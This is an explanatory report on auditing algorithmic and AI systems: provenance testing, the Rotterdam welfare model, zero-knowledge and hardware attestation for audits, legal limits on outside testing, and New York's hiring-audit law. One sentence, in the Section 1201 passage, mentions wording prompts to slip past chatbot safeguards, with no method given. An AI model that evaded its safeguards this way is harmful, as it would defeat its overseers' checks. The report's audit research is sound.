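An owner who can read the suspect model's weights has a better chance of showing that it is theirs. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) describes LeaFBench, a collection of 149 variants of well-known open models, including fine-tuned, merged and imitated ones. On 65 of these, a method called *SELF* (2025) detected 97.9% of related models at a 1% false alarm rate, and two older methods that also need inside access detected 88.8% and 62.7%. All three missed a model whose makers had mixed in only a very small part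 of another model.

To find a model's parent, *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) treats unusual similarity as evidence of descent, while acknowledging that independently developed models may also be very similar. Using more queries makes the measurement of similarity more precise, but it can't show what caused the similarity.

*Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) starts with a list of candidate parents and repeatedly picks out the one most similar to the suspect model, until the rest are statistically indistinguishable. At a 95% confidence level, the models it picks out include every true parent at least 95% of the time. This protects an owner whose model might otherwise be missed. A company accused of copying would want a guarantee that the method rarely picks out a model that isn't a parent, but the paper offers this only as the amount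 of data grows without bound.

### What has settled real disputes

In 2024, queries helped outsiders show that Llama3-V, a model that reads images and text, was derived from an earlier open model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. Llama3-V's developers hadn't credited the earlier model's makers, and they withdrew their model, as Nasery and colleagues recount. The same year, an anonymous user published a language model called miqu-1-70b. Its owner settled the question of whose it was by confirming that it was an internal model shared with early customers.

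A Chinese court has ruled on a copied model by comparing the models' internals. Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, had trained a model that turns people in photos and videos into animated characters. It sued Yiruike, the company behind the B612 app, over a similar effect. On 31 March 2025 the Beijing Intellectual Property Court upheld a judgment for Douyin, according to China IP Law Update's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court*. The court found the two models nearly identical in their architecture and in the data of their convolutional layers, the parts that detect visual patterns. Yiruike submitted no evidence of substantial differences.

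Douyin won under unfair competition law, not copyright law. The court protected the money and effort Douyin had put into the model and the commercial advantage the model gave it. An owner relying on this reasoning would need records of how they developed the model and evidence that the other side copied it. In September 2025, China's Supreme People's Court included a dispute over AI model weights in a list of typical cases meant to guide other courts, as China IP Law Update also reported.

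Comparing weights can mislead too. On 1 January 2026, the head of a South Korean company accused a rival, Upstage, of deriving its Solar Open 100B model from one by the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Upstage was competing in a government programme that required models to be trained from scratch. The accuser had found a cosine similarity of 96.8% between some of the two models' LayerNorm parameters, a small set of numbers that rescale signals inside a network. Upstage replied that this similarity would be high between any two such models. Cosine similarity is close to 100% for any two lists of positive numbers if the numbers within each list are roughly equal, so the figure meant little without a comparison with unrelated models.

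The next day, Upstage presented its complete training records at a public session broadcast on YouTube. According to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*, the accuser apologised on 3 January and said he had gone public before cross-checking his findings.

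## What do inside access and cryptographic proofs add?

Upstage cleared itself by opening its training records, which no outsider could have reconstructed from queries. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue that auditors generally need this kind of access. They want auditors to have the model's weights and internal signals, plus "outside-the-box" access to the code, training data, documentation and the developer's own test results. They wrote mainly about large AI models, but most of their arguments apply to a lender too.

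### The case against relying on queries

A large model accepts so many inputs that auditors have to guess which ones matter, and they can easily miss a failure that only a rare input triggers. An auditor who has the weights can calculate which small change to an input would move the output most, and search in that direction. With a simple credit model, the auditor could test every input. The loan form in the earlier example had 48 million possible versions, leaving out postcode and the sum wanted. A computer that scored 100,000 forms a second would finish in eight minutes, and the auditor could count the violations instead of estimating an upper limit.

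It is also hard to show that a model lacks a trait just by querying it. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might pander to its users' politics. An outsider can only collect conversations in which it doesn't. An auditor with inside access could train a classifier to predict from the model's internal signals whether the user is conservative or liberal. If the classifier fails, the model may lack the information it would need to pander. This is stronger evidence than the conversations, although the classifier might just be too weak to find the information. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are imperfect.

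Queries are also a poor way to find out why a system fails. *Gender Shades* showed which faces the services mislabelled, but not why. An outsider can't tell whether a result came from the model or the filters around it, or trace a fault to the training data. The developer may then train the model on the failed examples without fixing the underlying problem. Documents and internal test results help establish who is responsible by showing what the developer knew and which shortcuts it took. Casper and colleagues add that a weak audit can do harm by persuading the public and regulators to trust a system that doesn't deserve it.

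*Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* reaches a similar view from theory. It proves that no choice of queries beats random sampling for a model that can fit anything, and offers this result in the hope that it will help show that regulators need more than black-box access.

In 2021, while lobbying the EU over its AI Act, Google said there would always be better ways to check a system's performance than reading its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. It is a fair point about code alone, which Sandvig and colleagues also doubted would reveal discrimination, but it doesn't justify withholding weights or data.

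*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes a better case for queries. They give direct evidence of how the system behaves, work on any kind of model and carry fewer risks than deeper access. But it presents black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and leaves open when auditors need more, so it disagrees with Casper and colleagues less than it appears to.

Developers worry most about leaks. Casper and colleagues say a developer can keep the weights on its own servers and let auditors run tests there remotely, although some intermediate results would allow an auditor to reconstruct the weights. The developer can also host auditors on site, as nuclear facilities host international inspectors, and bind them to confidentiality, as financial firms do. In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI let in resident evaluators from outside organisations. AI companies regularly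 recruit each other's researchers, so their own staff may pose a greater risk of leaks than auditors.

Inside access also takes time and expertise to use, though the developer's own code can save auditors weeks of setting up tests. For uninvited outsiders, the main difficulty is getting access at all.

### What the Rotterdam files revealed

From 2017 to 2021, the Dutch city of Rotterdam used a model built with the consultancy Accenture to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by their risk of fraud. The city investigated about 1,000 of the highest scorers in an average year. Investigators visited some of them at home, reportedly sifting through laundry and counting toothbrushes. Outsiders could not query the model, which worked from 315 entries in the city's files.

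*Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023) describes how the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports made more than 100 freedom-of-information requests in a dozen countries. Of the dozens of cities it contacted, only Rotterdam shared its code. The city later handed over the model file when it faced possible court action. It withheld the training data for privacy reasons, but accidentally included it in the source code of some charts. The newsroom's *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm* explains that the reporters could carry out only a partial audit before they had that data.

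The model file let the reporters run matched-pair tests on a large scale. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Methodology*, they made two copies of the training records, one with everyone listed as a woman and one with everyone listed as a man, and scored both. Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to land in the high-risk group. In a similar test, people with poor Dutch were about 2.2 times as likely to land there as people with good Dutch. Parents were over-represented in the high-risk group by a factor of almost 1.7 in the original records, but by only 1.09 when the reporters changed nothing except parenthood. Most of that difference therefore came from other traits that go along with having children.

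Anyone able to send the model realistic records could have found these gaps. Other findings depended on the files:

- **The training data** contained only 52 people under 27, where a representative set would have had about 880. Yet age influenced the score more than any other entry, and being young raised it.
- **The code** included a script for checking whether the model picked out too many people of a particular gender, age, district or relationship status. Rotterdam confirmed that it had not used the script. The city said it suspended the model after similar internal checks found bias it couldn't remove.
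- **The internal evaluation** found the model only 50% better at predicting fraud than random selection.

One expert told Lighthouse Reports that the model was "essentially random guessing", which is a little harsh. Random checks found a violation, deliberate or not, in about 21% of cases. If the model did 50% better than that, about 32% of the people it flagged would have broken a rule, and the other two-thirds would have been investigated despite having broken none.

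Even with this access, the reporters couldn't compare error rates between groups the way ProPublica did for COMPAS, because the city didn't release the labels showing who had broken the rules. They also couldn't tell whether the groups with higher scores broke the rules more often.

Few outsiders get inside access. *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (Feathers, 2023) describes MiDAS, a Michigan system with a 93% error rate that denied unemployment benefits to tens of thousands of eligible people. Ten years after its launch, a lawyer for claimants still wasn't sure he had seen the algorithm. American agencies regularly refuse requests for information about such systems on the grounds that the details are trade secrets.

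### Proving a result without revealing the model

Cryptography lets an auditor check some facts about a secret model. The provider first publishes a commitment to the model's weights, using a digest like the one in the hidden-audit protocol. It then produces a zero-knowledge proof that it used the committed weights and calculated the result correctly. The proof reveals only the result.

*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) uses a common design in which the provider rewrites the calculation as equations that only add and multiply whole numbers. For example, dividing 17 by 5 becomes 17 = 3 × 5 + 2, with a check that the remainder is less than 5. The provider encodes the equations in polynomials (expressions such as x³ + 2x + 1), so that a false calculation gives a different polynomial from a correct one.

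The checker can then test a single random value of x. Two different polynomials of degree one million agree at no more than a million values. If the checker draws from 2¹²⁸ possible values, a false calculation has about a 3 in 10³³ chance of passing. The provider also mixes in random numbers so that the tested values don't reveal the weights.

Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi (2024), in *OATH*, apply zero-knowledge proofs to services such as lending. Their protocol has three phases:

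1. **Certification.** The lender commits to its model and to a set of test applications. It proves that the parity gap on those applications is within the tolerance.
2. **Answering.** Each applicant signs their form, and the lender signs its decision. The applicant sends the auditor a digest of both, which reveals neither.
3. **Audit.** The lender commits to its records of all these forms and decisions, and proves that the gap across them is within the tolerance. The auditor picks some records at random from each group. For each one, the lender proves that the committed model made the decision and that the record matches the applicant's digest.

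The third phase exposes a lender that chose flattering test applications or used another model for its customers. In effect, any real decision can serve as a control query, and the lender can't know in advance which ones will. To shift the reported gap by ε, the lender must falsify at least a share ε/2 of one group's records. If the auditor checks ν records from each group, the chance of catching the lender is at least

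1 − (1 − ε/2)^ν

The lender in the earlier example wanted to report a gap of 0.10 instead of 0.15, so ε is 0.05. Checking 182 records from each group would catch the lender with 99% probability, no matter how many customers it had.

Franzese and colleagues tested the protocol on a laptop with a simple linear model. Certification took between 10 seconds and 3 minutes, and answering a customer took about a quarter of a second. Auditing 7,600 records took about 84 minutes. With that many records, a lender that shifted the gap by one percentage point would escape detection about five times in a billion. (The paper gives the same figure for 1,000 records per group, but its formula gives 0.7% in that case.) The researchers estimate that a neural network with 42.5 million parameters would take 9.7 seconds per query. FairProof, an earlier system, needed about four minutes per query for a network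 with 130 parameters, but it proved a different kind of fairness, that the model treats similar individuals alike.

OATH has two weaknesses in practice. It normally meets the tolerance by giving each group its own cut-off score, so two applicants with the same score can get different decisions because of their sex or ethnicity, which discrimination law may forbid. It also depends on the customers being real. Suppose a lender approves 600 of 1,000 men and 450 of 1,000 women. If it submitted 100 excellent applications from fictitious women, its real model would approve them all. The gap in approval rates would fall from 0.15 to 0.10, and every proof would still be valid.

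### Training records and larger models

ZkAudit, by Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, also covers how the provider made the model. The provider commits to its training data and proves that it trained the model on that data. An auditor can then ask for any calculation on the data and weights, such as a search for copyrighted pictures, and get the answer with a proof. The protocol reveals the model's architecture but not its weights, and it doesn't protect against tampering with the training data.

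Proofs of training take much longer to make than to check. For an image classifier, proving one training step on one picture took 48 to 328 seconds, depending on numerical precision, while checking the proof took about 10 milliseconds. The researchers put the cost of a copyright or demographic audit on a set of 1,020 flower photographs at $108. An audit that required training a small film recommender twice, to see how changes would affect its recommendations, cost $8,456. They compare this with the $13 million that a company in the S&P 500 spends on an average financial audit, but auditing one small recommender is not equivalent to auditing a large company's accounts.

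*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) brings such proofs closer to practical use for language models by leaving training out of the proof. The provider commits to its model before the auditor picks the test texts, so it can't tune the model to them. The provider then proves how the model scores on those texts. For 512 tokens of text, proving took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion.

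These times are sums of separate measurements of the models' parts, so a complete proof may take longer. If each of 400 loan applications needed its own proof, auditing the largest model would take more than 14 hours. A lender could run such an audit once a year, but few customers would wait two minutes for each answer from a chatbot.

*FairZK* (2025) speeds up fairness proofs by calculating fairness from the model's weights and summary information about the inputs, without a particular dataset. It can produce a proof for a model with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds. *Certified but Private* (2026) describes the bounds from FairZK and OATH as weaker than its own. However, its proofs cover how a model behaves around individual inputs rather than the differences between groups that FairZK and OATH address, so neither kind of proof replaces the other.

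A provider could also attach a proof to each answer so a customer could check which model produced it. *NanoZK* (2026) divides the proof for a language model by layer, so a checker can save time by examining only some layers. The provider must commit to all the proofs before it learns which layers the checker will examine, or it could cheat in the rest.

All these methods need the provider's active cooperation, as *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* points out. They suit a provider that wants to show its system is fair without revealing the model, or one that a regulator can compel to take part.

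### Trusting a chip instead

Secure hardware can give similar assurance with far less computation, because it runs the model in the ordinary way instead of proving each multiplication. Some chips have a trusted execution environment, an area designed to keep out even the machine's owner. When the provider loads a program and a model into it, the chip computes a digest of them and signs it with a secret key linked to the manufacturer, a process called attestation. A customer can check the signature and compare the digest with that of the model the auditor examined.

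The customer has to trust the chip's manufacturer, which could misuse its keys to vouch for a machine that runs a different program. A design flaw might also let the provider extract a key or alter the program. Zero-knowledge proofs don't require trust in a manufacturer, but their users still rely on the cryptography and on the software that checks the proofs. With either method, somebody must also have tested the model, because a chip will also sign the digest of a discriminatory model.

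### What a valid proof leaves open

A proof that a gap is small on a set of test cases doesn't show that those cases resemble real applicants. An auditor can choose the cases, as in zkLLMPoT, or use real customers, as in OATH. Even a set of real customers omits people who never applied because they expected to be refused.

Cryptography also can't show that the auditor chose the right measure. The lender in the first section could have proved both that its error rates were equal and that its approval rates differed by 15 points. The developer of the hospital algorithm could have proved that the algorithm predicted costs equally well for both groups, although cost was the wrong thing to predict.

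A proof covers only the decisions that pass through the proven system. Besides using its model, Rotterdam picked people for investigation at random and through themed campaigns, such as checks on all young men on welfare in one neighbourhood. A proof about the model would not have covered either group. A lender could also use the proven model on its website and a different one in its branches, where customers would receive no proof and send the auditor no digest.

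## May an outsider lawfully test a system, and will a court accept the result?

Whether an auditor may run a test, whether a court will admit the result, and how much weight the result will carry are separate questions. An auditor who sends a lender 400 invented applications may breach the lender's terms of service and still obtain evidence that a court accepts, and a judge may give little weight to results from a test that the lender permitted in writing. Le Merrer and colleagues worked through these questions for French civil law in 2022, and one important answer has changed since.

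### Permission to run the test

Authorisation can come from a statute, as it does for a regulator, or from a contract with the provider. An uninvited researcher has neither. Many websites, including YouTube, forbid automated queries in their terms, so an auditor who sends queries with a script may be breaking a contract. Getting into a computer system without permission is a crime under Article 323-1 of the French Penal Code. An auditor who fills in the lender's public form is unlikely to break this law, but one who uses a borrowed password to reach the lender's internal tools could.

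Using real people's data brings further duties. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) counts almost anything done with information about an identifiable person as processing, even consulting it. An auditor who tests a recruitment engine with CVs found on the web therefore needs a legal basis, such as the consent of the people concerned. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of turnover. French criminal law also punishes collecting personal data by fraudulent, unfair or unlawful means with up to five years in prison and a €300,000 fine. Copyright and database rights may protect the material too. EU law exempts text and data mining for non-commercial research, but only if the researcher had lawful access to the data.

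To sue in France, a claimant also needs standing, meaning they would gain something or avoid a loss by winning. A refused loan applicant has standing, but a researcher who merely noticed the discrimination may not. Standing doesn't include a right to test the system, so the applicant has no more permission than the researcher to send the lender 400 forms.

### Evidence obtained by a trick

French civil courts used to treat illegal evidence and unfair evidence differently. A judge could admit illegally obtained evidence if a party could not win without it and the harm to other people's rights was strictly proportionate. Evidence obtained by a trick, or without the other person's knowledge, was inadmissible whatever the circumstances. Le Merrer and colleagues applied the necessity and proportionality test to both kinds. The difference mattered for audits because an application from an invented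 person is arguably a trick.

*Arrêt n° 673 B+R* (2023), a ruling by France's highest court for civil and criminal cases, the Cour de cassation, ended the absolute ban on unfairly obtained evidence in civil trials. An employer had secretly recorded two meetings with a sales manager around the time it dismissed him, and an appeal court in Orléans had refused to consider the transcripts. The Cour de cassation overturned that decision on 22 December 2023. If a party objects to such evidence, the judge must now weigh the right to prove one's case against the rights that the evidence infringes. The judge can admit the evidence only if it is indispensable and the infringement is strictly proportionate to its purpose. The Cour de cassation left it to a court in Paris to decide whether these recordings passed the test.

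One of its reasons was that the old rule could leave people with no way to prove their rights. It also noted that criminal judges may not reject a private party's evidence merely because that party obtained it illegally or unfairly, although public officials must collect evidence fairly. For this it cites a 2002 decision on tests for racial discrimination that the campaign group SOS Racisme had organised at nightclubs. Article 225-3-1 of the Penal Code now states that discrimination is an offence even if the victim asked for the service only to expose it, wording that fits a real tester better than an invented one.

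The new civil test is still demanding. LégiSocial, a French employment-law site, reports that when the court first applied the test, on 17 January 2024, it excluded an employee's secret recording of a meeting with staff safety representatives. The employee had made the recording to prove harassment, and the court found this disproportionate.

An auditor of a lender would face similar objections. If real applicants could have volunteered their records, or requested them under the GDPR, the lender will argue that invented applications were not indispensable. Le Merrer and colleagues expect judges to consider which rights the auditor infringed, whose, and how often. Sixty invented forms sent through the public website should therefore be easier to defend than thousands of CVs copied without consent. Even if the judge admits the results, the lender can still sue the auditor for breaking its terms.

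### The simpler audit makes the stronger evidence

A predicate audit, which checks a stated rule, is easier to design than a surrogate audit, which builds an imitation of the system. But Le Merrer and colleagues conclude that predicate audits expose the auditor to more legal risk, because they typically use existing profiles, CVs or photographs. A surrogate can be trained on records of invented people.

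The predicate audit does better in court, though, because it produces an answer that the system really gave, and a sceptical judge can have someone repeat the query by hand. With a surrogate audit, the provider can always dispute how well the imitation matches the original. French law lets judges decide how much weight to give such results, and Le Merrer and colleagues knew of no court that had yet considered a surrogate. They compare the uncertainty with that of DNA evidence, which can settle a paternity case but may be only secondary evidence in a criminal trial.

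The conclusion about legal risk does not apply to every audit, because the risk depends on the data used rather than the type of audit. A check on flight prices uses no personal data, and a matched-pair test can use invented people. Le Merrer and colleagues class the COMPAS investigation as a surrogate audit, but it relied on the criminal records of thousands of real defendants.

Their conclusion about weight is sounder, but it also has limits. A predicate audit is most persuasive when the law states a precise rule, such as a list of terms that consumer contracts may not contain. Words like "discrimination" need interpreting, so a provider can argue that the auditor tested something other than what the law forbids. Detailed technical standards under the EU's AI Act could give auditors more rules they can test directly. Repeating a query also works only until the provider updates its system.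 Le Merrer and colleagues say an auditor should notify the provider before going to court. Because the provider could then make that update, the auditor needs dated and preferably witnessed records before giving notice.

Statistical results can carry a lot of weight where the law shifts the burden of proof. Under the EU's equality directives, if a claimant establishes facts from which a court may presume discrimination, the defendant must disprove it. Courts in EU countries apply this rule, and the Dutch equality body applied it to the outside test of Meta's job adverts.

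Le Merrer and colleagues think surrogate audits are more useful for whistleblowing, since journalists and the public can act on a finding that would not persuade a judge. But an outside auditor may not count as a whistleblower. The EU's 2019 directive protects people who learned of wrongdoing through their work, which leaves out a researcher who never worked with the provider. National laws can go further. France protects anyone who reports a security flaw to the national cybersecurity authority, though bias in a lending model would not count as one.

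### Test accounts in American law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American anti-hacking law, makes it a crime to obtain information by accessing a computer "without authorization". For years, researchers feared that breaking a website's terms of service might count as unauthorized access. Christopher Wilson and Alan Mislove, who had worked on the Uber pricing study described earlier, wanted to post fictitious jobs and job seekers on hiring sites such as LinkedIn and Monster to see whether race or gender affected how the sites ranked candidates. They planned to state in each profile and advert that it was not real, but the sites' terms still forbade false information.

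Wilson and Mislove sued the government before running the study. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a judge of the US District Court for the District of Columbia held that their plan was not a crime. He distinguished the parts of the internet open to everyone from those behind a barrier, such as a password check, and found that terms of service are not such a barrier. They are long, they change and few people read them, so they give poor warning of what is criminal. Treating them as barriers would also risk "turning each website into its own criminal jurisdiction".

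The decision is narrow. It came from a trial court, so it doesn't bind other courts, and the judge noted that breaking a website's terms may still have civil consequences. He also left open whether a website could withdraw permission by sending a cease-and-desist letter. Because he found no crime, he dismissed the case without deciding whether the constitutional right to free speech protects this kind of research.

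The Supreme Court took a similarly narrow view of the law in June 2021, in *Van Buren v. United States*. According to the law firm Proskauer's *Supreme Court Ends Long-Running Circuit Split Over CFAA "Exceeds Authorized Access" Issue* (2021), the court held that people who are entitled to see information on a computer don't break this law by looking at it for an improper purpose. Liability depends on whether the gate to that part of the system is up or down. But Akin Gump's *Landmark Supreme Court Decision on Federal Anti-Hacking Law* points out that the court didn't say how someone must get around a gate to break the law. The court expressly left open whether a contract or policy could be a gate, so *Van Buren* supports but doesn't confirm the ruling for Wilson and Mislove.

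Section 1201 of the US Copyright Act may also restrict outside testing, because it forbids people to bypass technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Researchers asked for an exemption to test AI systems for bias and other faults. Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* reports that they were unsuccessful, although the government's telecommunications agency had supported them.

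The request was refused because the head of the US Copyright Office concluded, in *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), that the section doesn't prohibit what the researchers had described. She found that opening a new account with valid details doesn't bypass a technical measure, even if it breaks the platform's terms. On the evidence she had, neither does spacing out queries to stay within a limit, or wording a prompt to slip past a chatbot's safeguards. She added that this was "not an approval of this conduct", and a court could still disagree with her.

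### Promises not to sue

The US Justice Department has had a policy since 2022 of not prosecuting good-faith security research under the anti-hacking law, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. The policy may not cover fairness auditors, because a search for racial bias is not obviously security research. Ilona Cohen, chief legal and policy officer of HackerOne, which runs programs for reporting software flaws, told CyberScoop that the policy doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research.

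HackerOne (2026) offers companies a standard promise to fill the gap, the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. A company that adopts it agrees to treat such testing as authorised, not to take legal action, and to grant limited exemptions from its terms of service. It also agrees to support researchers if someone else brings a claim against them over authorised research.

The promise covers only AI systems that the company owns or controls. If an employer made the promise but rented its CV-screening model from another firm, an auditor who tested the model could still face a claim from that firm. The promise is also voluntary, and a company with something to hide has little reason to make it. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* describes a 2024 study of seven leading generative AI developers, which found that none offered outside testers comprehensive protection.

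### Researchers' rights to platform data

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives some researchers a right to data from platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large, meaning that at least 10% of the EU's population uses them each month. In August 2026 the Commission added Reddit and Roblox as platforms and ChatGPT as a search engine, according to Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*.

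The research must help people understand systemic risks in the EU, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to fundamental rights. Researchers also have to be independent of commercial interests and able to keep the data secure. There are two routes, for different kinds of data:

| | Article 40(12) | Article 40(4) |
|---|---|---|
| Data | What anyone can see on the service | Non-public data, such as recommendation histories and internal documents |
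| Available since | 2023 | 29 October 2025 |
| Who can apply | Independent researchers, with or without an institution | Researchers at academic institutions |
| Who assesses the application | The platform | A national regulator, in most cases Ireland's |

In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for breaches of the DSA, including €40 million for obstructing researchers' access to public data. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) describes the Commission's reasoning, which became public after a US House committee released the decision. For five months after the duty to provide access took effect, X had no process for assessing applications and granted none. In May 2024 it accepted 4.7% of applications. Three employees handled applications part-time, and X steered rejected researchers towards paid access, which cost at least $5,000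 a month for an equivalent service.

The Commission also decided that X may not use its terms of service to stop eligible researchers from scraping public data. Researchers don't need X's permission, but X can block a scraper it detects, and they would then have to show that they qualify. This puts them in a much stronger legal position than researchers in the United States, who may be safe from prosecution for breaking a site's terms but can still be sued. Marsh and Seiling, who both work on researchers' access to data, welcome the decision but note that it doesn't explain how a researcher can challenge an unfounded refusal. Peers adds that the EU's courts haven't yet settled whether individuals can sue platforms under the DSA.

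According to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (16 July 2026), X has promised to process applications faster, give free access and change its terms on scraping. It has six months to do so and must then submit an independent audit. The Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, had considered the plan insufficient, mainly because of how X proposed to audit the changes. The Commission accepted it anyway after clarifying several points.

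Action against other platforms has moved more slowly. EU Reporter's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025) describes provisional findings that both companies had failed to give researchers adequate access to public data. Meta made binding commitments in November 2026. The European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* describes them as covering users' reports and complaints, but doesn't mention researchers.

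The route to non-public data has so far produced very little. It became usable only in October 2025, when a delegated act (detailed rules that the European Commission adopts under a law) came into force. National regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). They had not approved any by mid-September, according to a talk given then by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS and summarised in Bruns's *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026).

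The conditions help to explain the delay. Applicants need a data management plan, a privacy risk assessment, and security that meets international standards. They must show that they can't get the data elsewhere, and they must apply separately for each platform they want to compare. They also have to guess what data a platform holds, because the catalogues that platforms must publish are still superficial.

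Even when Article 40 works, it gives researchers a right to data but not to experiment. It would let an eligible researcher collect the job adverts that LinkedIn shows publicly, but it doesn't clearly entitle anyone to create invented job seekers there, as Wilson and Mislove planned to do. A matched-pair test depends on controlling the inputs in this way.

### What authorities can demand

Lenders are outside the DSA, but the EU's AI Act of 2024 covers many of them. It classes software that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk, along with many tools for recruiting staff and deciding on welfare benefits. Article 74 gives market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce product rules, full access to the provider's documentation and to the data used to train, validate and test a high-risk system. Where appropriate, the provider must give this access through an API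 or another remote connection. For a bank's lending model, the authority is normally the financial regulator.

Source code is harder to get. The authority must give reasons for its request, and can have the code only if it needs it to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements. It must also have exhausted the tests it can run with the data and documentation, or found them insufficient. Article 74 doesn't mention the model's weights, which Casper and colleagues consider essential to a rigorous audit. An authority might still obtain them under its general powers over products.

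Equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights can obtain the documentation required by the EU AI Act. If the documentation doesn't show whether a provider has broken the law, Article 77 lets them ask the market surveillance authority to organise a test of the system. For general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, Article 92 lets the European Commission run its own evaluations, appoint independent experts to help, and request access to the model through an API or to its source code.

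An outside auditor has none of these powers but can give an authority a reason to use them. Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to believe that a provider has infringed the Act can complain to the market surveillance authority. The complainant doesn't have to be a refused applicant, so a researcher who would lack standing in a French civil court can still complain.

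## What have legally required audits achieved?

When the law requires a company to hire an auditor, the auditor doesn't need to pose as a customer or ask for a promise not to be sued. New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* forbids employers to use certain hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. The city began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues call New York the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems.

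### What the law asks for

The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar methods to screen job applicants, or employees up for promotion. The tool must also "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the city agency that enforces the law, defined that phrase in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). A tool meets the definition if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. The law therefore generally does not apply to an employer that gives equal weight to the tool's score and a recruiter's rating. It also generally does not apply to one that uses software only to search a CV bank or invite applications, according to the department's question-and-answer document, *Automated Employment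 Decision Tools* (2023).

The auditor can be anyone capable of impartial judgement who has not helped to develop, distribute or use the tool. During the audit, they may not work for the employer or the vendor (the company that makes or sells the tool), or have a significant financial interest in either. The city does not approve auditors or keep a list of them.

The auditor must calculate the four-fifths ratio from the earlier lending example, which the city calls an impact ratio. This is each group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. In the department's worked example, a tool selects 170 of 390 Black applicants (43.6%) and 412 of 797 white applicants (51.7%), so the ratio for Black applicants is 0.84. The auditor repeats this for two sexes, seven racial and ethnic groups, and the 14 combinations of the two. The law doesn't require a test for age or disability.

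Some tools score applicants instead of selecting them. For these tools, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. This can be badly misleading if the employer interviews only the top scorers. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply, and 50 from each score above the median. The ratio of the two shares is 1.00. If the employer interviews the 20 highest scorers, and 16 come from one group and four from the other, the ratio of the groups' interview rates is 0.25.

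Employers must post a summary of the audit in the jobs section of their website. It gives the audit's date, the source of the data, the number of applicants, the rate and the ratio for each group, and the number of people whose group is unknown. Employers must also tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The notice must explain how to ask for another selection process if there is one, but employers don't have to offer one.

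Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. In another of the department's examples, an employer scores applicants for "culture fit", and Asian women have a ratio of 0.33. The law would allow the employer to publish that figure and keep using the tool. Ordinary discrimination law still applies, but a different city agency handles those complaints.

### How few employers posted anything

For *Null Compliance*, 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 (4.6%) and notices to applicants from 13. Because each employer decides for itself whether its tool is covered, an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer has broken the law, uses no such tool, or has judged its tool exempt. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", and they did not conclude that the employers without posted audits were breaking the law.

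By September 2024, a crowdsourced tracker had found reports from 25 companies, two of which had since taken theirs down, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). Hilke Schellmann, a journalist who studies hiring software, told the news service that the law "has no teeth" and that employers could avoid it by claiming some human involvement. The exemption is a little narrower than that, because the law still covers a tool if the recruiter simply follows its score. But nobody outside the company can see how much weight the recruiter gives the score.

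Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) assembled the fullest collection of audit reports in *Auditing the Audits*. They spent hundreds of hours searching, because New York City keeps no public register and some employers replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address. By November 2024 they had found 44 reports, containing 116 audits, from 31 organisations. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had posted one, although an industry report found that over 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. Much of that software may fall outside the law, and not every company hires in New York, so the difference doesn't show how many companies broke the law.

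### What the published audits say

About half of the audits (53%) contained at least one ratio below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, rather than by sex alone. This is compatible with the result from Wright and colleagues, who found that 96% of the ratios in 13 distinct reports were above 0.8. If each of the 23 ratios in a full audit had a 4% chance of being low, about 61% of audits would contain at least one low ratio.

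Some low ratios will be due to chance. The "culture fit" example includes four Pacific Islander women, two of whom score above the median, which gives a ratio of 0.67. One more high scorer would have raised it to 1.00. The rules let auditors leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This avoids some unstable figures, but it means the smallest groups often get no result.

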